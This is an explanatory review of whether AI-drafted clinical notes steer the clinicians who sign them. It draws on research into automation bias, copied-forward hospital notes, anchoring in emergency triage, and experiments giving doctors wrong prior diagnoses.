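# Do AI-drafted medical records steer the clinicians who review them?

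## What it would mean for a draft to steer its reviewer

AI systems now write the first version, or *draft*, of many medical documents, including notes of clinic visits, summaries of hospital stays and replies to patients' messages. A clinician, the *reviewer*, edits and approves the draft before it enters the record or goes to a patient, and is responsible for the final version. Hospitals and regulators rely on the reviewer to catch the software's errors. A draft *steers* its reviewer if it causes them to reach a different judgment than they would have reached without it. Steering can help, as when a draft reminds a tired doctor of a drug allergy. It is a concern when the draft is wrong or slanted and the reviewer adopts its account of the case along with its wording.

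### What the clinician signs

A typical clinical note has four parts, abbreviated as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination findings and test results), assessment (what the clinician thinks is wrong) and plan (what will happen next). The assessment and plan contain most of the judgment. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital record has to justify the admission, support the diagnosis and describe how the patient responded to treatment, so a list of facts would not be enough.

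After a note is written, the next shift uses it to take over the patient, billing staff assign codes from it, and lawyers may argue over it years later. Ekstrom points out in *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), a review of how health systems evaluate AI documentation, that errors and omissions in the note reach these users too. AI summarisers now also use notes. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports that AI-written notes in a record made later AI summaries longer and lowered the share of their claims that were supported, though the share that were contradicted barely changed.

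Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that writing a note helps clinicians think as well as keep a record, because they decide what matters and test hypotheses as they write.

One common source of drafts is the *ambient scribe*, software that records a consultation and drafts a note from it. UTHealth Houston's *Ambient Documentation* describes the usual sequence. The clinician obtains consent, the software records the conversation, and an AI model writes a note under headings from the chief complaint to the assessment and plan. The clinician then checks, edits and signs the note. Because the draft includes an assessment, the diagnosis may already be on the screen when the review begins. Some products also assign clinical codes, fill in parts of the record or suggest referrals, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

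The clinician's final signature carries most of the legal weight. US hospital rules require whoever is responsible for a service to authenticate its entry in the record. For Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* tells doctors to sign entries that a scribe wrote for them. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that the July 2025 version makes clear this includes AI transcription. In New South Wales, the Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* tells doctors more bluntly: "You, and only you, are responsible for your records."

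In Britain, the review step also affects whether the law treats a scribe as a medical device. The medicines regulator holds that it is not one if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates objected that this leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products nobody trained them to assess. NHS England wants users to approve every output before further action, but its guidance also lists automation bias among the risks and calls liability "largely uncharted". A signature establishes who is responsible for the text, but it is much weaker evidence of how the signer reached the judgment in it.

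### Four biases in one patient's chart

Doctors steered one another long before AI drafts existed, and psychologists have named the ways this happens. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a case that contains nearly all of them. A woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and rheumatoid arthritis came to an emergency department with two months of worsening breathlessness, a cough and recent weight loss. The resident handed her over to the night doctor as a patient admitted for a flare-up of heart failure. She died of tuberculosis. She had been taking infliximab, an arthritis drug that suppresses the immune system, for months, but the team learned of it only on the fourth day.

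*Framing* is what a text puts first, leaves out or states as certain, whether or not its individual facts are correct. The handover put heart failure first, presented it as settled and left out the weight loss. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives a clearer example, in which a scan request can mislead even if every word of it is true. The request describes a young patient with a mass and "probable Crohn's disease", and the radiologist then reads the mass as Crohn's and discounts cancer.

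*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first estimate or diagnosis one sees. It happens in an individual reader's mind, and can happen even when the text is neutral. In one case, a ward team kept to a diagnosis of heart failure for three days while the patient's cough and breathlessness persisted, and the senior doctor dismissed the view of two junior residents that the X-ray pointed to lung disease.

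*Diagnostic momentum* occurs when a tentative diagnosis becomes accepted as it passes through several clinicians' notes. In this chart, an emergency resident recorded a working guess, and one handover later the problem list contained no alternatives to that guess and cited two test results as confirmation.

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. Researchers first described it in aviation. In the same chart, the ordering software filled in the wrong form of heparin by default, the resident did not notice, and the pharmacist did not question it. This is a small example of automation bias, although Mull and colleagues do not call it that. Specialists distinguish omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from commission errors, where they follow wrong advice.

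An AI draft could set off all four at once, though how strongly is less clear. The evidence for framing is direct. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), a small experiment, the frame around a case affected whether clinicians named a given diagnosis and whether they named it first. But most of the work on automation bias concerns alerts and recommendations. Ekstrom points out that a recommendation concerns one decision, whereas a drafted note describes the whole encounter and tends to fail by omitting things or silently rearranging them. Ekstrom expects the same over-trust to carry over to notes but calls this an open empirical question. Fluent, assured prose might make the over-trust worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, found no study that had tested this directly.

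### Three things that can go wrong in review

Claims that "doctors miss AI errors" or "doctors defer to AI" run together three outcomes that need separate measurement.

A *missed factual error* is the easiest to score, because a researcher with the recording or the chart can count such errors before and after review. For example, a draft states that a patient takes no immune-suppressing drugs when she does, and the reviewer signs it. In another example, from NHS England, the software mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis.

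An *adopted framing* may involve no error. Suppose a draft of the case above had listed every symptom and drug correctly, but opened with heart failure and put the weight loss in the ninth line. A reviewer could verify each sentence and still focus on the heart. Fact-checking will not detect this, so one has to compare the emphasis and certainty of the final text with what the reviewer would have written without the draft.

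A *changed decision* is a different diagnosis, test or treatment, and it matters most to the patient. The other two outcomes predict it only weakly. A reviewer can overlook a wrong date of onset with no consequence, or correct every fact and still order a diuretic when a doctor who hadn't seen the draft would have ordered a chest scan. Evidence about the first outcome is therefore of little use in judging the third, for which evidence from routine use is thinnest. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of ambient scribes in real clinics, and none had tested effects on clinical reasoning or looked for automation bias.

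### Why counting edits does not settle it

*Edit distance* is easy to calculate in any system that stores both the draft and the signed version. It counts the changes needed to turn the first into the second, usually as single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions, and is often given as a percentage of the draft's length. A low figure may suggest that the draft was good, but doesn't prove it. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), two physicians edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they found them acceptable, and the paper used the share of text they kept as "a direct measure of clinical utility".

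That reading assumes reviewers catch the errors. A reviewer who fixes both errors in one draft leaves the same kind of edit log as a reviewer who fixes only two of ten errors in another. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors changed only 34 of 144 AI-drafted answers to patients. Most of the answers seem to have been good, so the doctors were right to leave some of them unchanged, but one doctor said they left an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong".

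High figures are no easier to interpret. Deleting the word "no" from "no chest pain" removes three characters, including the space, and reverses a finding, while trimming a wordy paragraph removes hundreds and may change nothing of substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) makes a related criticism of text-similarity scores, which give a total for the note without showing what content changed. Sorting the edits by content helps with that, but it doesn't show what the reviewer would have concluded without a draft, which one needs to know to judge whether the draft steered the review.

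### The comparison that can show steering

Nobody can observe that missing judgment for one doctor and one patient, because a doctor who has read a draft cannot go back to judging the case without it. Researchers can instead compare averages across many clinicians. They can give the clinicians the same cases and randomly assign who works with a draft and who works without one. They can also give everyone a draft and randomize which drafts contain a *planted error*, a mistake put there on purpose, or which of two framings of the same facts each reader gets.

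These designs measure different things. Comparing a draft with no draft measures the whole effect of the tool, including whatever a doctor loses by not composing the note, if Coiera and Fraile-Navarro are right that composing is part of the thinking. Comparing a correct draft with a wrong one, or two framings of the same facts, isolates the effect of the content. A study with all three conditions (no draft, correct draft, wrong draft) can show both whether the tool helps overall and how much worse people do with a wrong draft than with none.

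Before generative AI, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one plainly unsafe medicine. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts, in some it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine, and in some it flagged a safe one instead. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect ones. They could open a drug reference with one click and had been warned that alerts were occasionally wrong. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a measurable difference. Because the study tested students and pop-up alerts, its percentages should not be carried over to doctors and drafted notes, but its design is the right one for testing whether drafts steer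 their reviewers.

Many later experiments lack the unaided group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice had planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The second group clearly did worse than the first, but the trial cannot show whether it did worse than it would have done without any advice. Commit-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the draft, would supply that unaided baseline in daily work.

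### A worked example, with invented numbers

Drafts can steer doctors strongly when they are wrong and still reduce errors overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors working unaided make a particular mistake in 10% of cases. They make it in 4% of cases when the draft is correct, and let it through in 60% when the draft contains it. Steering on wrong drafts is then 60 − 10 = 50 percentage points, which is a large effect.

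If 5% of drafts contain the mistake, then out of 1,000 cases, 950 come with a correct draft and 50 with a wrong one. Doctors would make 38 mistakes in the first group and 30 in the second, for a total of 68, or 6.8%. Unaided doctors would make 100. The correct drafts would prevent 57 mistakes and the wrong ones would add 25.

The balance tips if wrong drafts become common enough. Write *w* for the share of drafts that are wrong. Drafts and unaided work come out even when

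4(1 − *w*) + 60*w* = 10,

which gives 56*w* = 6, so *w* is about 10.7%. In general the break-even share is the unaided error rate minus the rate with correct drafts, divided by the rate with wrong drafts minus the rate with correct drafts. The same formula works on the prescribing experiment.

| | Unaided | Correct output | Wrong output | Break-even share of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 4% | 60% | 10.7% |
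| Lyell and colleagues: unsafe medicine missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 58.7% |
| Lyell and colleagues: safe medicine refused | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% | 3.6% |

The last two rows come from the same students and the same software. Unaided, the students were poor at spotting unsafe medicines, so even quite unreliable alerts would have helped them. They seldom refused safe medicines, so correct alerts had almost nothing to improve, and a few false alarms would cancel the gain. The drop from 7.4% to 5.3% was not statistically significant, so the true break-even point there could be zero. A hospital therefore can't judge whether a system helps its reviewers from the system's error rate alone. It also needs to know how well they do each part of the task without the system.

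The 6.8% also doesn't show whether doctors make the same mistakes. Unaided doctors tend to go wrong in different places, whereas everyone who reads a given wrong draft sees the same mistake. If two doctors review each invented case unaided and err independently, both make the mistake in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cases. If both work from the same draft, the figure is 0.95 × 0.04² + 0.05 × 0.60², which is just under 2%. The drafts therefore lower the error rate for a single reader but raise the rate at which two readers both err. Real doctors are not fully independent, since everyone finds some cases hard, so the 1% is too low and the gap may be smaller or absent. Still, a second reader generally protects least against errors that come from a shared source. A colleague who sees only the signed note may be even worse placed to catch them, because nothing on the page shows which sentences began as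 a draft.

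## Copied text in hospital notes

A hospital doctor who copies yesterday's note into today's is in much the same position as the reviewer of an AI draft. In teaching hospitals, residents (doctors in specialist training) write a progress note on each patient every day. The quickest way is *copy-forward*, which means carrying all or part of an earlier note into a new one. The resident then updates what has changed and signs. This means the resident sees an assessment and plan before deciding anything about today, and has to notice what no longer fits.

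Copied text is only a partial parallel to AI drafts. It was usually right when first written and became outdated, while an AI draft describes today's visit and can be wrong from the start. Residents also know that copied text came from a colleague or from themselves, which might make them trust it more or less than a machine's. Copying is therefore better evidence on whether people update inherited text than on whether they would catch something a machine made up.

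### Telling copied text from typed text

Copied and typed sentences look the same on the page, but Epic, a record system common in large US hospitals, records the source of every character in a note, using 12 categories. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) merges these into three. *Copied* text is what the note's author pasted from elsewhere in the chart. *Templated* text, such as a table of blood results, appears automatically. *Direct* text is what the author typed or dictated. According to MedCity News, Epic hides this information by default, but doctors can choose to see it.

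Researchers without such logs have to look for matching text, which can overstate copying. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick et al., 2021) used both methods on clinic notes from Oregon Health & Science University. In 2018 the median note was 58.8% identical to the same author's previous note on that patient, but authors had copied only 14.7% of the text on average, according to the logs. Templates supplied another 55.9%, which probably explains much of the gap. A template that pulls in the same medication list at every visit produces identical text without anyone copying it.

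Like edit distance, neither method shows whether the author reread the old text and agreed with it or never looked at it.

### How common copying became

The early studies counted notes that contained any copied text. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) summarises several. Reviewers who read 1,891 notes from the Veterans Affairs system in Salt Lake City found copied text in about 20%. A computer search for matching runs of at least 40 words found it in 9% of 167,076 Veterans Affairs notes. Later studies measured the share of text that was copied, and their figures are much higher. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UCSF Medical Center study*, clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, typed 18% of the text in more than 23,000 progress notes, copied 46% and imported the rest.

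The largest count of duplicated text comes from *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). It covers every note written in the University of Pennsylvania's health system between 2015 and 2020, more than 104 million. The researchers counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author.

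The share of duplicated text rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection begins in January 2015, so the first notes had few earlier ones to match, and because the hospitals changed their inpatient record system partway through. In Oregon, where Rule and colleagues compared each note only with the one before it, the share rose more slowly, from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018.

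### Errors in intensive care notes

Grattan and colleagues checked whether copied text was accurate in the medical intensive care unit of the same Oregon university. They first traced the sources of text in 60,127 progress notes that residents and attendings (the senior doctors who supervise them) wrote from 2017 to 2022. The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The notes also grew by 21%, to a median of about 11,000 characters, so by 2022 a resident was typing or dictating roughly 1,000 of those characters. The copied share of attendings' notes did not change.

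The share of text that residents copied was almost unrelated to how many notes they had to write that day (the correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Copying looks more like their normal way of working than a response to a heavy workload.

The team then randomly selected 180 notes written by residents in 2022 and dropped seven because the patient had left the unit that day. One reviewer examined the copied text in the other 173, with the typed and templated text masked. The reviewer compared the copied text with medication records, radiology reports, signed orders and consultants' recommendations, and counted an error wherever it didn't match those records for the 24 hours before the note's final revision. The reviewer found 521 errors, an average of about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

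| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: something happened but is missing from the copied text | 320 | An order for ampicillin every four hours, absent from the plan |
| Commission: the copied text contradicts what happened | 143 | "Holding quetiapine", while the patient was still receiving it |
| Temporal: the text was right once but events have overtaken it | 58 | "Stopping dobutamine", which the team had since restarted |

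Omissions made up 61% of the errors. The assessment and plan contained 450 of the errors (86%), and the review of imaging contained the rest. Eighty-six were in the daily safety checklist, which is meant to make someone check again each day. The errors were concentrated in the assessment and plan partly because the reviewer could not check some other parts of the notes. Laboratory results came in by template, so there was no copied text to check, and nobody can verify months later what a patient said that morning.

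Only the temporal errors became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). They also rose slightly with the time the patient had spent in hospital (0.15). A statement can only be out of date if someone wrote it earlier, so more old text and more days in hospital create more chances for this error. Omissions don't depend on old text in this way, because a resident can forget to add a new antibiotic whether the plan is 40% copied, 80% copied or typed from scratch.

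The method may also have made the results less reliable. The reviewer worked with the typed text masked, so an antibiotic that the resident had typed below the copied plan might still have counted as missing, which would inflate the number of omissions. The error categories also overlap. The reviewer classed "No new imaging", carried forward from two days earlier, as an error of commission, although it looks like a stale statement. The sample had few mostly typed notes for comparison, since the middle half of the notes were between 42% and 67% copied.

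A bigger gap is that nobody checked the typed text, so the study cannot show that copied text is less accurate. Residents may make more or fewer errors when writing afresh than the three per note found in copied text. The study also had no second reviewer, so it is unclear how far another doctor would have agreed. It covers one unit, where patients' conditions change by the hour, and a day-old plan may be less out of date on an ordinary ward. An earlier hospital audit, which the review *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) cites, found errors in 58% of notes with copied text.

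Grattan and colleagues also did not assess how much the errors mattered. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study, did so using notes from general medical wards at two Seattle hospitals, where the median note was 66% similar to the previous day's. A physician compared 88 pairs of successive notes and rated the risk from the carried-over text, finding minimal or some risk in 23 pairs (26%) and major risk in none. One note had surgeons taking the patient to the operating room "today" when they had done so the day before. Another included a plan to obtain an MRI whose results appeared elsewhere in the same note. An alert reader would probably recognize these errors. But with only 88 pairs, the study could easily have missed a major risk present in as many as 3% of notes, a rate at which it would occur regularly on a busy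 ward.

### Old text and old judgments

Many of the Oregon errors in copied plans seem to be failures to update the text rather than errors of judgment. The reviewer found them by comparing the note with what the team had done. If the patient is on ampicillin and the plan leaves it out, someone had already decided to give ampicillin. The outdated plan is a problem for the next reader, but the mismatch suggests that the old text did not steer whoever wrote the order.

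The same method would miss the case of most interest here. If residents copy a wrong diagnosis for a week and order treatment for it, the note and the orders will agree, and the reviewer will find no error.

A mismatch can also mean that the note misled clinicians. In a case described by Zhang and colleagues, an admission note stated that the patient would receive heparin to prevent blood clots. Doctors copied the statement for four consecutive days, and nobody ordered adequate clot prevention. The patient was back in hospital two days later with a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Clinicians seem to have read a plan as a record of treatment given. The note also disagreed with the medication record in the quetiapine example, so counting mismatches cannot distinguish a late note from a missed treatment.

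In the Oregon data, the closest evidence of one doctor adopting another's view is text written by someone else, which appeared in the assessment and plan of 46% of the notes. Much of this may be honest agreement, since a resident who takes over a patient has no reason to reword a sound plan. Copying is harder to defend in the physical examination, which is supposed to record what the doctor found that day but came entirely from another author in 10% of the notes.

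Readers overlook errors in text carried over from earlier records, sometimes for years. *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a 56-year-old man whose problem list included a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. The entry had been there for several years when a doctor new to the practice noticed it. The article gives no sign that anyone treated him differently because of the error.

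People usually cite *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013) for a link between copying and missed diagnoses. The researchers searched the records of two US health systems for patients who came back unexpectedly within 14 days of a primary care visit in 2006 or 2007. Physicians read the charts and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors, including 13 from a comparison group of visits without an unexpected return. In 7.4% of the 190 cases, the clinician had copied earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error in 35.7% of those cases.

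These percentages amount to about 14 cases of copying and five in which it contributed to the error. Those five are 2.6% of all the errors, but with so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 6%. The figure has since been given more weight than five cases can support. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, tells them that copying "led to" 2.6% of errors in one study, and a later paper from Taiwan wrongly calls the figure a diagnostic error rate. The reviewers recorded copying only for visits with an error, so nobody can tell whether it was more common at those visits than at visits without one.

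Other problems were more common than copying in the same charts. In 81.1% of the cases, the clinician wrote down no alternative diagnoses. In 15.3%, the clinician had not reviewed earlier documentation, which is twice the share that involved any copying. Clinicians can miss a diagnosis by ignoring the existing record as well as by relying on it. The data are almost twenty years old, and copying was probably less common then than it is now.

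A 2017 systematic review by Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues concluded, in AHRQ PSNet's summary, that copying is common but that evidence of harm to patients remains limited. Later studies have mostly added evidence about the copying itself. Steinkamp and colleagues measured the amount of copied text, while Grattan and colleagues checked whether notes matched events. Gagliardi and Rudd (2018) raise the concern that trainees who copy may know their patients less well in *Sometimes determination and compromise thwart success*, an account of a study of copying that ran into trouble. Testing whether copying changes a doctor's conclusions or feeds diagnostic momentum would require comparing doctors who start from yesterday's note with doctors who start from a blank page.

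### Why clinicians keep copying

Clinicians know most of this and copy anyway. For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 of them at the Oregon university, from medical students to senior faculty. All said that copying can put errors into notes. They also called it "a survival mechanism" and a "necessary evil", and one faculty member thought trainees could not do without it. The interviewees volunteered while the institution was discussing whether to restrict copying, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

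Defenders of copying argue that pasting in a radiologist's report avoids the errors that retyping or dictating it can introduce. Copying also preserves continuity, because a patient's history and the reasons for past decisions mostly stay true from one day to the next. In Payne and colleagues' focus groups, nurses wanted detailed notes and used them to explain the plan to families.

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that duplication is a rational response to the way record systems work. Each visit and each author needs a separate note, so information that should be in one place ends up in hundreds. Their example is notes of telephone calls, which contain little duplicate text but average only 42 new words each, compared with 798 in an inpatient admission note. A doctor would have to open about a dozen call notes to read 500 new words. Copying old information into the latest note keeps it where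 a colleague will see it, but makes the note longer and harder to search. On this view, the 50.1% figure mainly reflects how badly the software stores lasting facts and is weak evidence of how carefully doctors think.

Copying text may not save doctors time. Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics in which copying did not help doctors finish their charts sooner and may have been associated with delays and more after-hours work. This does not prove that copying slows doctors down, since those who are already behind may copy more. Some of Corby and colleagues' interviewees hoped that AI would remove the need to copy. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, but did not check the notes' accuracy.

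### What happened when hospitals restricted copying

Grattan and colleagues write that banning copy-paste "has been shown to reduce hospital readmissions". One of the studies they cite, *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is about a filter rather than a ban. From July 2016, the record system at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei would not save a progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier ones. The hospital's measure of copying fell from 35.7% to an average of 23.7% over the next two and a half years. It rose again for a few months about a year in, then levelled off.

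Readmissions within 14 days for the same diagnosis fell from 3.46% to 1.5%, but there are reasons to doubt that the filter caused this. The study has no comparison hospital and only six months of data from before the change. The hospital was also training its staff in documentation and began using electronic medication notes in 2017. The timing doesn't fit well either, because readmissions averaged 2.68% in the first 11 months, while copying was falling, and then dropped to 0.86% in the months when copying was rising. Deaths and length of stay did not change.

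The filter slowed discharge summaries, at least at first. The share that doctors completed within three days fell from 93.7% before the filter to 87.6% by May 2017, then recovered. Cheng and colleagues did not assess whether the uncopied notes were accurate. A similarity filter also blocks only reused wording, so a doctor can reword yesterday's conclusion until the system accepts it, without reconsidering whether the conclusion is right.

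Other hospitals have restricted copying by section. Santa Rosa Memorial in California forbids it for the chief complaint, the review of symptoms, the physical examination, and the assessment and plan, unless the doctor cannot get the information from the patient (NDA Journal, 2024). Some doctors there said they would oppose a complete ban, though they generally agreed that copying was a serious problem. By contrast, the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Reducing Copy and Paste in Progress Notes* describes a template at Howard County General Hospital in Maryland that carries forward only the assessment and plan, prompts the doctor to edit them, and leaves the patient's account and the examination blank. The doctor has to gather the day's facts afresh, but with the previous day's interpretation already in the note.

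## Diagnoses already written in the chart

When a hospital carries yesterday's assessment into today's note, the doctor is expected to read the earlier diagnosis and still judge the patient independently. The same is true when a doctor reads a referral letter or takes over from a triage nurse. Researchers have measured how well doctors do this without AI, using emergency department records and experiments that give doctors a colleague's opinion.

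### Heart failure in the triage note

In US Veterans Affairs emergency departments, a triage nurse fills in a "Patient Visit Reason" field before a doctor sees the patient. If a patient with heart failure is short of breath, the nurse may write "SOB" (shortness of breath) or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. A pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) also causes shortness of breath, but a doctor who has settled on heart failure may not look for one.

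Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, compared 108,019 such visits by patients already diagnosed with heart failure, at 104 facilities between 2011 and 2018. The researchers excluded patients who had recently collected blood thinners, because they were less likely to have a clot or were already being treated for one. The triage note named heart failure in 4,392 visits (4.1%). The results below compare those visits with the rest, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

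| | Note named heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot when the note named heart failure, and the tests they did run came about 15 minutes later. The difference in diagnosed clots had disappeared by 30 days, so Ly and colleagues conclude that the label was associated with a delay in diagnosis.

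The evidence for that delay comes from very few patients. Emergency doctors diagnosed two clots in the group whose notes named heart failure. At the other group's rate, they would have diagnosed about ten. Those two were 5% of the 43 clots found in that group within a month, compared with 231 of 1,081 (21%) in the other group. Most clots were found later whatever the nurse had written, and Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis overall. They also don't know whether the delay harmed anyone.

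### Why the comparison is close to a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, chance or habit sorts people into groups roughly as random assignment would. Differences in whether triage notes mentioned heart failure come fairly close to this. The patients all had heart failure and the same complaint, and the diagnosis was already in their records, so mentioning it at triage gave the doctor little new information. The researchers also compared visits to the same doctor, which removes the effect of some doctors ordering more tests than others.

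But the two groups of patients differed. Those whose notes named heart failure had averaged 0.9 hospital admissions for it in the previous year, against 0.5 in the other group. Fewer of them had a fast heart rate (13.7% against 21.2%), low oxygen (7.1% against 12.7%) or a previous clot (11.1% against 12.6%), so even an unbiased doctor would have had reason to test them less. Adjusting for these differences narrowed the gap in testing only slightly, from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6, but the records omit things a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as swelling in both legs. The nurse may have recognised someone who came in often with flare-ups. Or the patient may have told both the nurse and the doctor that it was the heart failure again, and so influenced the doctor directly.

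Ly and colleagues found that clots were about equally common in both groups, which is their best evidence that unrecorded signs didn't justify the drop in testing. If they had, the group whose notes named heart failure should have had fewer clots. The argument is good but imprecise. The confidence interval allows for a clot rate in that group anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher, and a rate a fifth lower would justify some of the drop in testing. The 30-day count also includes only diagnosed clots, so if doctors on the ward kept testing these patients less, their true clot rate could have been higher than the recorded one.

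Aberegg and Graham questioned whether this was anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that the anchor in the classic experiments is a number, which pulls people's estimates toward it even when it is plainly random. A diagnosis is different because it is relevant information. Ly and Song (2023), in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, accepted the point about numbers and agreed that controlled experiments would help.

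### Giving doctors the wrong diagnosis

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the clearest experiments on how an earlier diagnosis affects the next one. Each of 156 medical students in Basel assessed a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack and was voiced by an experienced doctor. The patient said that his family doctor had sent him in and, depending on the student's randomly assigned group, that the family doctor thought it was a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (the wrong diagnosis) or simply an emergency. The rest of the script was identical, but students who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four.

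Of the students given no diagnosis, 92% recognised the heart attack. Hearing the correct diagnosis raised this only to 94%, while hearing the wrong one, pulmonary embolism, cut it to 27%. Of the students who heard the wrong diagnosis, 60% repeated it as their own conclusion. They had used their extra minute poorly, typically asking only one question relevant to whether the patient had a clot. Students who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to avoid the error. Students who knew from the textbook that these features matter were no more likely to ask about them.

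The team then tested 44 hospital doctors. Of those given no diagnosis, 95% were right, compared with 65% of those given the wrong one. The researchers stopped at a planned interim check because the result was already clear. Stopping early tends to exaggerate effects, and with so few doctors the true drop could be from about 10 to 50 percentage points. Doctors told it was a clot were also less likely to give nitroglycerin, a heart drug (21%, compared with 76% of those given no diagnosis). Still, 21 of the 23 doctors given the wrong diagnosis either named the heart attack or ordered a full heart tracing, which would probably have revealed it, compared with only 54% of the students given the wrong diagnosis.

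A similar paper-based experiment found no such harm. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave Dutch medical interns six referral letters, two with a correct suggestion, two with a wrong one and two with none. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored much the same in all three conditions. The only clear effect was on the number of alternative diagnoses they considered, which averaged 1.85 without a suggestion, 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one.

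Staal and colleagues suggest that inexperienced doctors resist the suggested diagnosis because they reason more deliberately. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Basel results, since the students there were at least as inexperienced. Perhaps the format matters more. An intern reading a letter has all the findings on the page, whereas the students had to decide what to ask, so the wrong diagnosis could affect which findings they gathered as well as how they interpreted them. The study by Staal and colleagues was also small enough that it could have missed a loss of about ten points, though not one as large as in Basel.

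The format can't be the whole explanation, because qualified doctors did accept wrong suggestions on paper. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) gave 38 residents eight cases, each headed by a diagnosis to accept or reject within 75 seconds. Residents accepted 80% of the correct diagnoses. The paper's text reports that they accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its average scores work out at 41%. Even the lower figure looks high, since 15 similar participants had diagnosed 82% of the same cases correctly without suggestions. Whether the first four suggestions were all correct or all wrong did not affect how readily residents accepted later ones, though four cases may be too few to build up trust or suspicion.

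In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 residents as they read 12 cases, each with a provisional diagnosis from "a colleague". Residents who rejected a wrong suggestion and reached the right diagnosis spent longer on the findings that supported the right diagnosis (6.3 seconds against about 4) and longer on the case as a whole. Those who accepted the wrong suggestion looked at the same findings for as long as residents who had the right diagnosis from the start. They saw the contrary evidence but didn't give it enough weight, and they were just as confident.

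| Share of correct judgments | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, students | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| Meyer and colleagues, doctors | 95% | not tested | 65% |
| Staal and colleagues, interns (referral letters) | 46% | 57% | 51% |
| van den Berge and colleagues, residents | pilot only | 80% | 59% |
| Staal and colleagues, residents (eye-tracking) | not tested | 57% | 20% |

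The eye-tracking result in the last row can't show how much of the gap is harm from wrong suggestions and how much is help from correct ones. In the referral-letter study, correct suggestions seem to have helped partly by supplying knowledge the interns lacked. Only 2 of 12 interns recognised a twisted ovary unaided, compared with 6 of 12 when the letter suggested it.

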